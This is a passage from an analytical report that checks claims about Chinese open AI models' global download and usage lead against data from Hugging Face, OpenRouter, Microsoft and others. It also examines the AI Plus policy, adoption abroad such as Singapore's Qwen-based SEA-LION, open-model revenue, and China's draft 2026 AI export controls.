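Many derivatives are only compressed copies, so Lambert and Brand exclude the most common kinds of these copies, along with any model that has five or fewer downloads. They find that adaptations of Chinese models rose from 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, with Qwen alone accounting for 69 percent. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent as interest in Mistral's early models faded.

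A study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea suggests that this is happening outside China too. It covered 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that 49.3 percent were built on a Chinese model, 35.9 percent on an American one and 14.9 percent on a Korean one. The Chinese share was 22 percent in 2025.

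This answers one doubt about the download figures, that Chinese users might account for most of the lead. But a developer can publish an adapted model that nobody uses, so even counts of derivatives measure what programmers build on more than what their customers rely on.

### OpenRouter's tokens

Chinese media often cite OpenRouter's token counts, probably because they measure use more closely than downloads do. Zhang reports that models on OpenRouter processed 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026. Chinese models accounted for 34.25 trillion, just under half, and stayed ahead of American ones for the fifteenth week in a row.

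Zhang's description of the 69 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in a week as "global AI model usage" is far from accurate. According to the January Xinhua article, China's national data agency put the country's own consumption at more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025. At that rate, China alone used three times as many tokens in a week as OpenRouter handled worldwide more than a year later.

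Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they found its choice of models and its user base too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that developers cannot reach through another service. OpenRouter's data leaves out both companies' direct use of OpenAI's services and Airbnb's private use of Qwen, so the missing traffic could favour either country. It probably undercounts American companies more, because they sell so much directly.

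Token counts also give cheap models more weight than revenue figures would. 凤凰网 lists prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At those prices, $50 buys one million output tokens from Claude or more than 11 million from GLM.

As with downloads, the share depends on which models the total includes. Lambert and Brand, also using OpenRouter's data, put Chinese models' share of tokens at 72.7 percent in January 2026, up from 2.8 percent 14 months earlier. Their total covers only the ten most used open models each month, while Zhang's includes closed models such as Claude.

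Figures from another service, the web developer platform Vercel, are less dramatic. Open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests there in June, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

OpenRouter's rankings also show that downloads are a poor measure of how much a particular model is used. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, though it had far fewer downloads than Qwen. Xiaomi had 27.2 percent with a model that was released only in December and had very few downloads. Llama had dropped out of the top ten by August 2025 but was still second in total downloads the following March. When Chinese models took the first six places on OpenRouter in summer 2026, 龙 named Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu among their developers, but not Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

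Lambert and Brand argue that all the usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That is true for countries, since China leads in both usage and downloads, but their data show large differences between the two for individual companies. Downloads probably measure what people run on their own machines or load in tests, while OpenRouter measures what they pay to use by the token.

### The "nearly 30 percent" claim

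This difference helps explain why Cheng, citing the MIT–Hugging Face study, said in January that DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had "nearly 30 percent" of global use. That cannot be their share of downloads in the study. DeepSeek-V3 had 1.0 percent of the year's downloads. Kimi K2 ranked below the tenth model, which had 0.8 percent, so together they had at most 1.8 percent. Text-generating models made up about a fifth of downloads among the most popular models in 2025, so counting only those would raise the maximum to roughly 9 percent.

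The figure of nearly 30 percent is believable, however, as a share of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alone processed up to 75.6 percent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data in June 2025. The most likely source is therefore the usage study that OpenRouter published in December 2025, a month before Cheng's article. Cheng does not mention that study, so the link is an inference, but crediting the figure to the MIT–Hugging Face study is wrong either way. Readers who saw the claim next to the 17.1 percent would naturally have assumed that both figures measured the same thing.

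### Claims that hold under every count

All four national counts confirm Minister Li's claim in March that Chinese open models ranked first in downloads over the past year. The counts that track changes over time all show that China rose quickly from a minor position and drew level with the United States around mid-2025.

China does not lead in downloads over the whole history of open models. Longpre and colleagues count downloads of all kinds of open models from 2020 to August 2025, and they attribute more than four times as many to American organisations as to Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand put China ahead, but they count only language models and start in late 2023.

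There is also no single reliable figure for the size of the lead. Chinese organisations had between 8 and 59 percent more downloads than American ones, depending on the period, the models included and how repeats are treated.

The evidence on use is more limited. China also leads in adapted models and in tokens processed through OpenRouter, so automatic scripts don't explain the whole download lead. But both measures miss companies that run models privately and customers who buy directly from a developer, and those two groups may well account for most of the world's AI use.

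## Whether the lead shows strength across the industry, and what policy had to do with it

Wei read the download share as a sign of the "overall strength" of China's AI industry, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. China has at least five developers of very good open models, and by one estimate from August 2026, such models are only two to three months behind the best closed ones. But China appears to be much further behind the United States in the size of its largest computing clusters and, at least until recently, in private investment.

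The AI Plus policy explains little of the download lead, because the government published its main document in the month the study's data ended. Earlier public spending on education and computing probably helped, but DeepSeek's success and the companies' own commercial plans explain more of the lead.

### More companies release models, but Qwen dominates

Many more Chinese companies released open models in 2025 than in 2024. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- to ninefold.

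The third part, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), adds companies that had only built applications, such as Meituan, the phone maker Xiaomi and the video site Bilibili. They began training their own models once R1 made strong reasoning cheap.

Quality is a better test than a count of releases, which gives a minor experiment the same weight as a flagship model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute and its DigiChina project, used rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote. On 4 December 2025, 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made 15 of them, and Zhipu, Moonshot and Meituan had made the other seven, including the top three.

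This is good evidence for Wei, because Chinese companies would still have had the best open models without DeepSeek and Qwen, which account for about 83 percent of China's downloads in the MIT–Hugging Face study. But the ranking is not fully reliable. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such leaderboards, and that many models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own tests.

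People's choice of models to build on is far more concentrated. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models based on Qwen, compared with 27,000 based on Meta's Llama and only 6,000 based on DeepSeek. Without Qwen, the American Llama family would be well ahead of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese one.

CAICT, where Wei works, also reports that the number of companies actively developing and releasing base models, which others adapt, has fallen significantly. The number of companies publishing on Hugging Face can still rise, because many releases are specialised tools or adaptations of someone else's model. The decline need not be a bad sign, since young industries often consolidate, but it makes a rising number of releases weaker evidence that the industry is broadening.

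CAICT's report and Wei also differ on what the 17.1 percent measures. The report describes it as Chinese models' highest monthly share of downloads, while Wei describes it as their share over the past year. The study itself supports Wei's description.

### How far behind the best closed models

China's best models come close to the best closed American ones. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in December 2025, models from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu scored only slightly below the top closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI on Chatbot Arena. The differences were so small that they all ranked joint first.

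The gap between Chinese open models and the best closed ones has also narrowed. In August, Chen and He (2026) reported in the trade newspaper China Electronics News that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica put it at two to three months, down from six to nine. They do not explain how he measured it, so the estimate is only a rough guide. They also quoted Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who expected China to catch up with the leading American companies by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest.

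The gap in a particular skill can also be larger than an overall estimate suggests. When CAICT tested leading language models, the Chinese ones matched foreign ones in basic abilities but were clearly behind in reasoning. CAICT calls this weakness one of the main causes of the overall gap. It published these results in January 2026, the same month as Wei's article, which does not mention them.

A lag of two or three months is small, and few countries have a developer that close behind. The lag hardly matters for sorting invoices or answering routine customer questions, but it matters more to a customer who wants the best available programming agent. If that agent runs on a closed model, the customer's choice will not appear in the download figures.

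### Chips and money

The gap in computing power is probably much wider. CAICT describes giant clusters that companies and governments are building, including xAI's Colossus 2, with 550,000 advanced Nvidia chips in its first phase and about a million planned in total, and an OpenAI project equivalent to four or five million chips. It also mentions plans in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, but no Chinese project of that size.

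That concerns only the largest sites, and the overall gap between the two countries could be smaller. Hugging Face puts China's total computing capacity in 2025 at about 1,590 exaflops, among the highest in the world. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Much of that capacity is spread over many sites, which can still serve customers well. But training the largest models usually takes huge numbers of closely connected chips, so a lack of giant clusters should hurt China most in developing the most advanced models.

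Open models may help to reduce this weakness. According to CAICT, they give Chinese chipmakers well-known software to test and improve their products on, and some Chinese chips now run R1 about as accurately as Nvidia's H800. Helping chipmakers is one of the few concrete ways success with open models could strengthen the rest of the industry. But accuracy in running a finished model doesn't show that a chip is fast, inexpensive or suitable for training.

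Investment was similarly lopsided in the first half of 2025, when American AI companies raised $38.1 billion and Chinese ones $3.67 billion, less than a tenth as much, according to CAICT. Chen and He report that DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first round of outside funding in 2026, almost twice what the whole Chinese industry had raised in those six months. They do not give an American figure for 2026, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

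China's AI industry also has strengths that download counts don't measure. ByteDance's cloud service processed about 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to CAICT, compared with Google's 42 trillion. ByteDance releases only selected models and competes mainly through its own products, such as the chatbot Doubao, which had over 100 million daily users by December. Wei could have supported a claim about the whole industry better with ByteDance's traffic than with download counts from an American website.

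Even so, CAICT describes the use of AI in Chinese industry as hard to get started and often shallow. That is a significant admission, because AI Plus is meant to spread AI through industry.

### What the government means by AI Plus

The central document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus opinions. In Chinese government usage, "opinions" are instructions to ministries and local governments, which then write detailed plans. The opinions cover science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public governance and global cooperation.

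The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it wants China to become a fully "intelligent economy" and society by 2035. The document setting these targets does not explain how officials should measure adoption. The 70 percent target would be easy to meet if having a phone with a built-in assistant counts, but very hard if only regular use of an AI agent does.

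Most of the document is about using AI, for example in factories, farm machinery, elder care and city management. Open source is one of eight supporting measures. The State Council wants to support open-source communities, reward contributors and develop "internationally influential" projects. It also wants universities to consider counting open-source work towards students' credits and when assessing academic staff. In the section on global cooperation, it calls for open and accessible AI, particularly to help poorer countries.

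The other measures include better chips, cheaper computing, public investment and government purchasing. They could eventually affect model developers more than the passage on open source does.

Local governments and ministries have since added their own plans. Chongqing's city government issued its plan on 13 December 2025 and set the 70 percent target for 2026, a year ahead of the national date. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up plan translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls for 1,000 model companies and a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

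The government announced AI Plus in its work report of March 2024, before it issued the 2025 opinions. The broader policy goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which already promoted open source. In the first part of its series, Hugging Face loosely calls the 2017 plan China's "AI+" strategy. The third part makes a more useful distinction, in which the 2017 plan set the direction and laid foundations, and the 2025 opinions turned to large-scale use.

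### The new five-year plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026 (USCC, *China Bulletin*, 2026), and the government published it on 14 March (Digital Policy Alert, *State Council published outline of 15th Five-Year Plan*). It is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

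The 15th Five-Year Plan extends AI Plus and raises its status. The official text has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, followed by one on using digital and intelligent technology across the economy. Zhang Weiwei, one of the scholars in the Global Times discussion, reads the plan as confirming that AI Plus will go ahead in full. An English translation, Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, includes a commitment to a nationwide computing network.

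Chen and He quote a line about building an open-source system and improving how it operates. City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere* lists open-source AI alongside computing clusters and the digital transformation of companies. The government's commitment to open source was therefore clearer in 2026 than before Chinese models took the lead, perhaps partly because of those models' success.

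### The opinions came after the downloads

The State Council approved the opinions on 31 July 2025 and issued them on 21 August, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. They became public on 26 August. By then the period covered by the 17.1 percent figure was almost over, and the models that contributed most to China's share had been online for months.

| Date | Model releases | Policy |
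|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | | Work report announces AI Plus |
| Aug 2024 | Study's one-year window opens | |
| Sep 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5 | |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| Apr 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3 | |
| Jun 2025 | Baidu releases Ernie 4.5 | |
| Jul 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2, Zhipu releases GLM-4.5 | State Council approves the opinions |
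| Aug 2025 | Study's window closes | Government publishes the opinions |
| Dec 2025 | | Chongqing issues its plan |
| Mar 2026 | | Legislature approves the five-year plan |

Alibaba and DeepSeek had both begun releasing open models in 2023, before the government announced AI Plus in March 2024, so the policy did not prompt them to start. Given the dates, companies could still have responded to the announcement or acted in expectation of it.

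Also, AI Plus probably did little to raise the 17.1 percent figure directly, because it mainly encourages Chinese organisations to use AI, and Hugging Face is not directly accessible from mainland China. A factory in Chongqing that installs Qwen is more likely to download it from a Chinese site such as ModelScope, and that download would not count towards the figure. AI Plus could still raise the figure indirectly if domestic sales paid for better models that foreigners then downloaded. That would take time, so it is a more plausible explanation for part of the growth in China's lead in 2026 than for how the lead began.

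### The narrower claim about applications

None of this refutes Wei, who ties AI Plus more to the spread of applications than to downloads. That claim is easier to defend, especially since Wei also credits "long-term practice", which must have started well before August 2025. Figures on AI use within China allow a rough test of the claim about applications.

Daily use in China rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the national data agency. It grew about 300-fold in the 18 months to June 2025 and less than fivefold in the next nine months, so the boom was clearly under way before the State Council issued its AI Plus opinions. But the early growth started from a tiny base, and about four-fifths of the March 2026 volume was added after June 2025. AI Plus may well have helped sustain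 the boom.

Local government agencies also began using DeepSeek's models before the opinions came out. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 agencies had already built versions of the models into their systems, two months after R1's release and five months before the opinions. Officials did not need a national plan to take an interest in such a widely discussed model, though the 2024 announcement may have made it easier for them to spend money on it.

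### Scarce chips and low prices

Like the experts Cheng cited in January, Meinhardt and colleagues argue that American export controls, which began in October 2022, pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models. Many adopted the mixture-of-experts design. R1, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Scarcity could also be a reason to publish the weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let them run the model on their own machines. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Zhipu, which do not have large cloud businesses, but not Alibaba, which runs China's leading cloud service and has the most downloaded open models. The controls also do not explain why so many companies switched to publishing their weights in 2025, more than two years after the controls began.

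Low prices are another common explanation, and Luong treats them as a main cause of the global uptake of Chinese models. They probably explain much of China's success on OpenRouter, where customers pay by the token. They explain downloads less well, because the weights of Llama and Google's Gemma are also free, and someone who downloads a model pays the cost of running it rather than the developer's price per token.

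Alibaba's range of model sizes is an advantage. The Qwen3 family includes models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a programmer can choose one that fits a phone, a laptop or a server. Since small models attract far more downloads than large ones, that range probably added more to Alibaba's download total than its prices did.

### Why companies give their models away

A company that releases a model gives up control over something expensive, so it needs to gain something in return. Like Gu, CAICT points to paid services built around the free model, such as technical support and customisation. Alibaba can rent its servers to companies that build on Qwen. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on the premises of public-sector clients with strict security requirements. Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain how profitable these strategies will be.

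Researchers at the companies also have their own reasons to support open releases, which earn them credibility in the worldwide AI community. Many also believe that outside developers will help improve the technology.

The companies also loosened their licence terms. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. R1 and Qwen3 came with licences that let almost anyone use, change and redistribute them, so a business that might have avoided V3 for legal reasons could use R1 without that concern.

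DeepSeek's example seems to be the best explanation for the sudden shift towards open models in 2025. Before R1, most Chinese AI companies kept their best models closed. Hugging Face argues that DeepSeek changed this by showing with R1 that a team with limited resources could compete, and by publishing methods that others could copy. According to Hugging Face's data, Baidu and Moonshot moved towards open releases between February and July 2025. Baidu's move is the strongest evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because its chief executive had been one of China's leading advocates of closed models.

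Competition explains why one company's success could change so many minds. When a rival gives away an equally good model, a company will find it hard to charge for access to its own, and releasing that model at least keeps developers interested in it. Hugging Face describes the Chinese companies as coordinating "by constraint" rather than by agreement. They faced similar chip, financial and regulatory limits, so similar choices made sense without anyone in Beijing having to arrange them.

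This explains the growing number of Chinese developers better than it explains the 17.1 percent share. The companies that followed DeepSeek contributed little to that share, because most of the downloads went to DeepSeek itself and to Alibaba, which was already releasing models. R1's popularity and the breadth of the Qwen family explain more of it.

Li Zheng offers a cultural explanation in the Global Times discussion, writing that Chinese tradition values spreading useful techniques for the common good, while American culture treats technology as property to protect and sell. But Meta led open AI for years, and Chinese companies mostly preferred closed models until early 2025. Their shift to open models took six months, so a centuries-old tradition cannot easily explain it.

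### What the state contributed

Chen and He credit China's open models to a "systematic" combination of policy, facilities and cooperation. They cite support policies in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, and a national open-source AI community with more than 11 million users and 70,000 models. These figures date from the summer of 2026, so they are better evidence of what the government has built since the lead appeared than of what caused it. Chen and He themselves trace the wave of open releases to R1.

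The state's older contributions are more convincing causes. Meinhardt and colleagues point to decades of investment in engineering education and public research, which gave companies many skilled people to hire. The government also planned eight computing hubs and ten groups of data centres, many of them in regions with cheap land and electricity. Hugging Face argues that R1 was the catalyst that finally put much of this infrastructure to use. These contributions came early enough to matter, although they would have helped developers of closed models just as much.

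Direct state support varied by company. State investors helped fund Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University. DeepSeek came out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it succeeded with little if any direct support from the state. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder to a government meeting only after the company's V3 model attracted wide attention.

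Some government attention may have made developers' work harder. USCC reports that China's leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware, which could slow them down as long as foreign chips are better. Some DeepSeek executives have reportedly been placed under travel restrictions. Meinhardt and colleagues see no sign that policy is about to change, but they warn that a serious AI incident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models quickly.

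## Whether open releases lead to Chinese AI being deployed abroad

Chinese open models have spread abroad, but Wei's examples do not show this because Wei names no open model in them. Singapore's national AI programme is a clearer case because it built a language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Microsoft has also found that DeepSeek is popular in Russia, Belarus and parts of Africa. Chinese developers probably do not earn much from this, because anyone can run an open model without paying the company that made it.

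Deployment abroad grew in 2026 without replacing open releases, which also grew. Under the export controls that China drafted in October, publishing a powerful model's weights would be easier than installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers.

### Wei's examples

Wei names no supplier, contract or starting date for the systems in NEOM, Dubai, Vietnam and Thailand. China Daily's reworked article of 28 January repeats those examples almost word for word, also without naming a supplier, so it does not count as a second source. Wei's photo captions are more specific, but they describe other examples. For instance, the text describes drones that watch for forest fires and check power lines, while the photo shows a DJI drone on a glacier preservation mission in the Peruvian Andes.

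The last column below is a judgement based on the type of product, since Wei does not describe the software.

| Example | Supplier Wei names | What the customer gets | Link to open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEOM and Smart Dubai | none | Sensors and software for resources and security | possible |
| Factories in Vietnam and Thailand | none | Camera inspection, maintenance forecasts | possible |
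| Drones in southern Europe and Latin America | DJI, in a caption | Aircraft with AI vision | unlikely |
| Hospital in Málaga | United Imaging, in a caption | MRI scanner | unlikely |
| School in Thailand | none | Teaching system for Chinese lessons | possible |
| Farms in Africa and South Asia | none | Crop diagnosis by phone | plausible |

The drones and the scanner are probably product exports separate from the open releases. DJI was selling drones around the world years before Alibaba released its first Qwen model in 2023, and a hospital that buys an MRI machine pays mostly for the hardware.

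It is harder to tell whether sales of factory systems abroad would depend on open releases. Luong describes Chinese manufacturers fine-tuning small open models on pictures from their own production lines, and a supplier could sell the same kind of system in Vietnam. But companies used cameras to find scratched parts long before Qwen existed, and a supplier can train its own small vision model.

The farming example comes closest to showing a link with open models. China Daily reports that programmers in Nairobi are building a crop-disease app while Alibaba and Huawei promote open models to African start-ups, but it names neither the app nor the model behind it.

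China Daily also suggests that Chinese AI might do well in Africa because Huawei and ZTE supplied much of the continent's data centres, 5G and fibre-optic equipment, and Transsion, another Chinese company, makes many of its smartphones. A telecoms company that already buys its network equipment from Huawei may well buy AI from Huawei too, whether or not the model's weights are public.

### A Singaporean model built on Qwen

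In November 2025 AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, released a version of its SEA-LION language models built on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025). SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) began in 2023 and is part of a S$70 million national programme, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025).

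A government can avoid most of the work of training a model by starting from someone else's. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The Singapore version was then trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). That is one new token for every 360 in the original training. The resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages.

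Chinese state media emphasized this. China Daily (2025) called it "a significant expansion of China's open-source AI models on the global stage". A year later, it was still the main foreign example in Gu's article for People's Daily, which said SEA-LION itself was trained on the 36 trillion tokens.

AI Singapore built versions of SEA-LION v4 on both a Chinese and an American model, so TechNode's headline is too simple when it suggests that Singapore left one country's technology for another's. The American model was Google's Gemma 3, and an earlier version of SEA-LION used Gemma 2, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. AI Singapore returned to Alibaba for a later version, and its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists Qwen3.6-27B as the base.

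SEA-LION is good evidence that an open release can lead to serious work abroad, paid for by a foreign government. It is weaker evidence of deployment in Wei's sense, because SEA-LION is a model that others still have to turn into a service that a bank or a clinic uses. Airbnb's customer support, which runs on Qwen, is closer to what Wei means by practical use, although Airbnb built it without paying a Chinese supplier.

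### Where people use DeepSeek

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) contains the widest survey of DeepSeek's spread. Microsoft collects anonymised data from its own products on which AI services people use, then adjusts the results for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. It estimates that 16.3 percent of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

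DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Jiang put its share at 11 to 14 percent in African countries including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Use was low in North America and most of Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

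A market share can make a product seem more widely used than it is. If Microsoft counts shares by users, and 14.1 percent of a country's working-age people use AI (the Global South average), a 12 percent share for DeepSeek would mean that about 1.7 percent of working-age people there use it.

The African figures are probably less certain than the others. Many Africans go online only by phone, and Microsoft has few products on phones, so the results must depend heavily on the adjustments. Microsoft also sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek and has a large stake in OpenAI, but this gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's success.

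Microsoft gives several reasons for DeepSeek's spread. DeepSeek published its weights under a permissive licence, and its chatbot is free and needs no credit card. Huawei and other partners promoted it in Africa and built it into telecoms services. Some of its strongest markets are countries where American services face restrictions, so people in Belarus or Cuba may be using DeepSeek because they have few alternatives.

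Only the first of those reasons involves open weights. Someone in Addis Ababa who uses the free chatbot would have the same experience if DeepSeek kept its weights secret. Openness may still have helped indirectly, by making DeepSeek famous and letting partners such as Huawei run the model themselves.

Chinese AI can be popular with a country's developers but not with its public, as in South Korea. Hardly anyone there used DeepSeek in late 2025, according to Microsoft, yet Korean developers built nearly half of their new models in 2026 on Chinese ones. A study of chatbot use would leave out those developers, and download counts would leave out nearly all of the public, who mostly used ChatGPT and other services.

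### Why a download earns its maker nothing

A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing. If it runs Qwen through another hosting company, such as the American firm Together AI, Alibaba normally still receives nothing. Alibaba earns money only if the company uses Alibaba's own service or buys something else from it.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the usage and revenue of open and closed models with data from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens and earned nearly 96 percent of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study.

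Open models produced 20 percent of the tokens but earned about 4 percent of the revenue, because closed models cost about six times as much per token. That 4 percent covers open models from every country, and the companies that hosted the models took part of it.

Open models were cheap because hosting companies competed to serve the same weights. They also caught up with the best closed models within three to six months. Many customers still paid more for a closed model even when an open one scored better. Nagle and Yue suggest that these customers may have found switching costly, trusted a familiar brand or been wary of foreign models, but cannot tell which reason mattered most. Wariness of foreign models would be a particular problem for Chinese developers, and cutting prices might not solve it.

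Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They acknowledge that benchmarks can miss things customers care about, so the true figure may be lower. Customers would keep the money they saved. If Chinese open models won much more of the world market, total spending on AI models could fall by more than the makers of those models gained.

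Token shares have since changed considerably. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported in June 2026 that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, counting only models that could be classed as open or closed. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, they would take about 73 percent of the revenue with 31 percent of the tokens. In *Open Weights vs Closed Weights*, the software company MindStudio reports a similar split on Vercel's platform, where open models overtook closed ones in tokens between June and August but closed developers kept most of the revenue.

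OpenRouter probably makes open models look more popular than they are elsewhere. Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people willing to switch between models, and those people are more open to trying a free one.

### How a free model can lead to sales

Developers of closed models charge per token, for subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT Plus and for customizing models for customers, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*. Developers of open models can sell all of these too, but any competent rival can offer the same model.

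The original developer can gain a small advantage by launching a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to Lawfare, an American website on national security law. For those 11 days, anyone who wanted to use K3 presumably had to go through Moonshot or a partner it had chosen. The stricter licences on some newer Chinese models could extend that advantage.

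Alibaba also sells cloud services. In *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, Alibaba Cloud announced a worldwide contest for developers to build AI agents with Alibaba's models on its Qwen Cloud service. A start-up that builds its first product there may stay as a paying customer as it grows. But because the model is open, the start-up could also move it to a cheaper host.

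A free model can bring work to its developer's cloud service. AI Singapore, for example, used Google Cloud's training service to build the version of SEA-LION based on Google's Gemma. Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version and may hope to gain work in the same way.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn abroad

Two Chinese developers published prospectuses before listing their shares, which can be used to check how much of their revenue comes from abroad. One of them, Zhipu, sells models to companies and governments. Cheng reports that 11.6 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from abroad in the first half of 2025, and that Southeast Asia contributed the bulk of that, about 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million). If "the bulk" means more than half, Zhipu's foreign revenue for those six months was less than 36 million yuan (about $5 million).

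That is tiny for a company that Cheng uses as an example of China's AI expansion, though Cheng says this expansion was at an early stage. The figure also comes too early to test whether open releases bring in foreign customers, because Zhipu released GLM-4.5, one of its most important open models, in July 2025, just after the period ended.

MiniMax instead sought users around the world from the start, with apps for voice, video and other creative work. This is deployment abroad, but it does not depend on open weights. The New York audio producer in Cheng's article, for example, could use MiniMax's app even if nobody could download the model behind it.

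So neither company shows that open releases lead to overseas revenue. Zhipu's 2026 results would be a better test, because by then foreign developers had spent a year using its open models. They would be more useful still if Zhipu reported customers who first came across an open GLM model separately from those who came through its sales staff.

### Open releases continued in 2026

Open releases became more important over the rest of the year, although the shift to practical applications that Wei described in January could have meant they would become less important.

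In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House. In November, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. The newspaper also reports that many Chinese technology companies released open models in quick succession during the year.

In the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, about three and a half times as many as in early August. That was 17 trillion a day, compared with more than 500 trillion a day within China. OpenRouter's figures understate foreign use because they cover only part of it, but the gap suggests that Chinese AI is still used mainly in China.

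Wei may have meant only that applications were becoming a larger part of China's influence abroad while open releases continued. That could be true, but Wei gives no overseas sales figures for any year, so readers cannot tell from the article whether applications were growing faster than open releases.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. From that day, companies had to register transfers of the listed technologies, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft bans some exports outright, including technology that uses AI to write malicious software. Others are "restricted" and need a licence.

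A model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Rong Zhihui lists these thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would still be covered because it ranks in the top ten.

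What happens next depends on how the model reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry explained the rules to Xinhua roughly as follows.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| They download weights that are already public | no control |
| The developer publishes new weights | automatic licence |
| They use an app, a website or an API (a connection for programmers) | no control |
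| They run a lightweight version on their own device | no control |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | automatic licence available |
| The developer installs it locally in other ways | licence required |

Rong concludes that, in practice, the rules would not affect the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because those versions are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so that exemption does not cover it.

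The draft would therefore most restrict a kind of deployment that Wei praises, in which a Chinese company installs a complete system for a foreign customer. If a city government wanted to run an unpublished, top-ranked Chinese model on its own servers, the developer would need a licence. A camera that checks car parts would probably fall outside the rules, because its model is far too small to meet the thresholds.

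The draft also gives developers a commercial reason to keep their best models on their own servers and charge foreigners for access, which needs no licence. The officials who discussed limiting foreign downloads in July would have kept services open to foreign customers, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. If the government did that, China would move from open releases to paid deployment, but because of a restriction rather than the commercial progress Wei describes.

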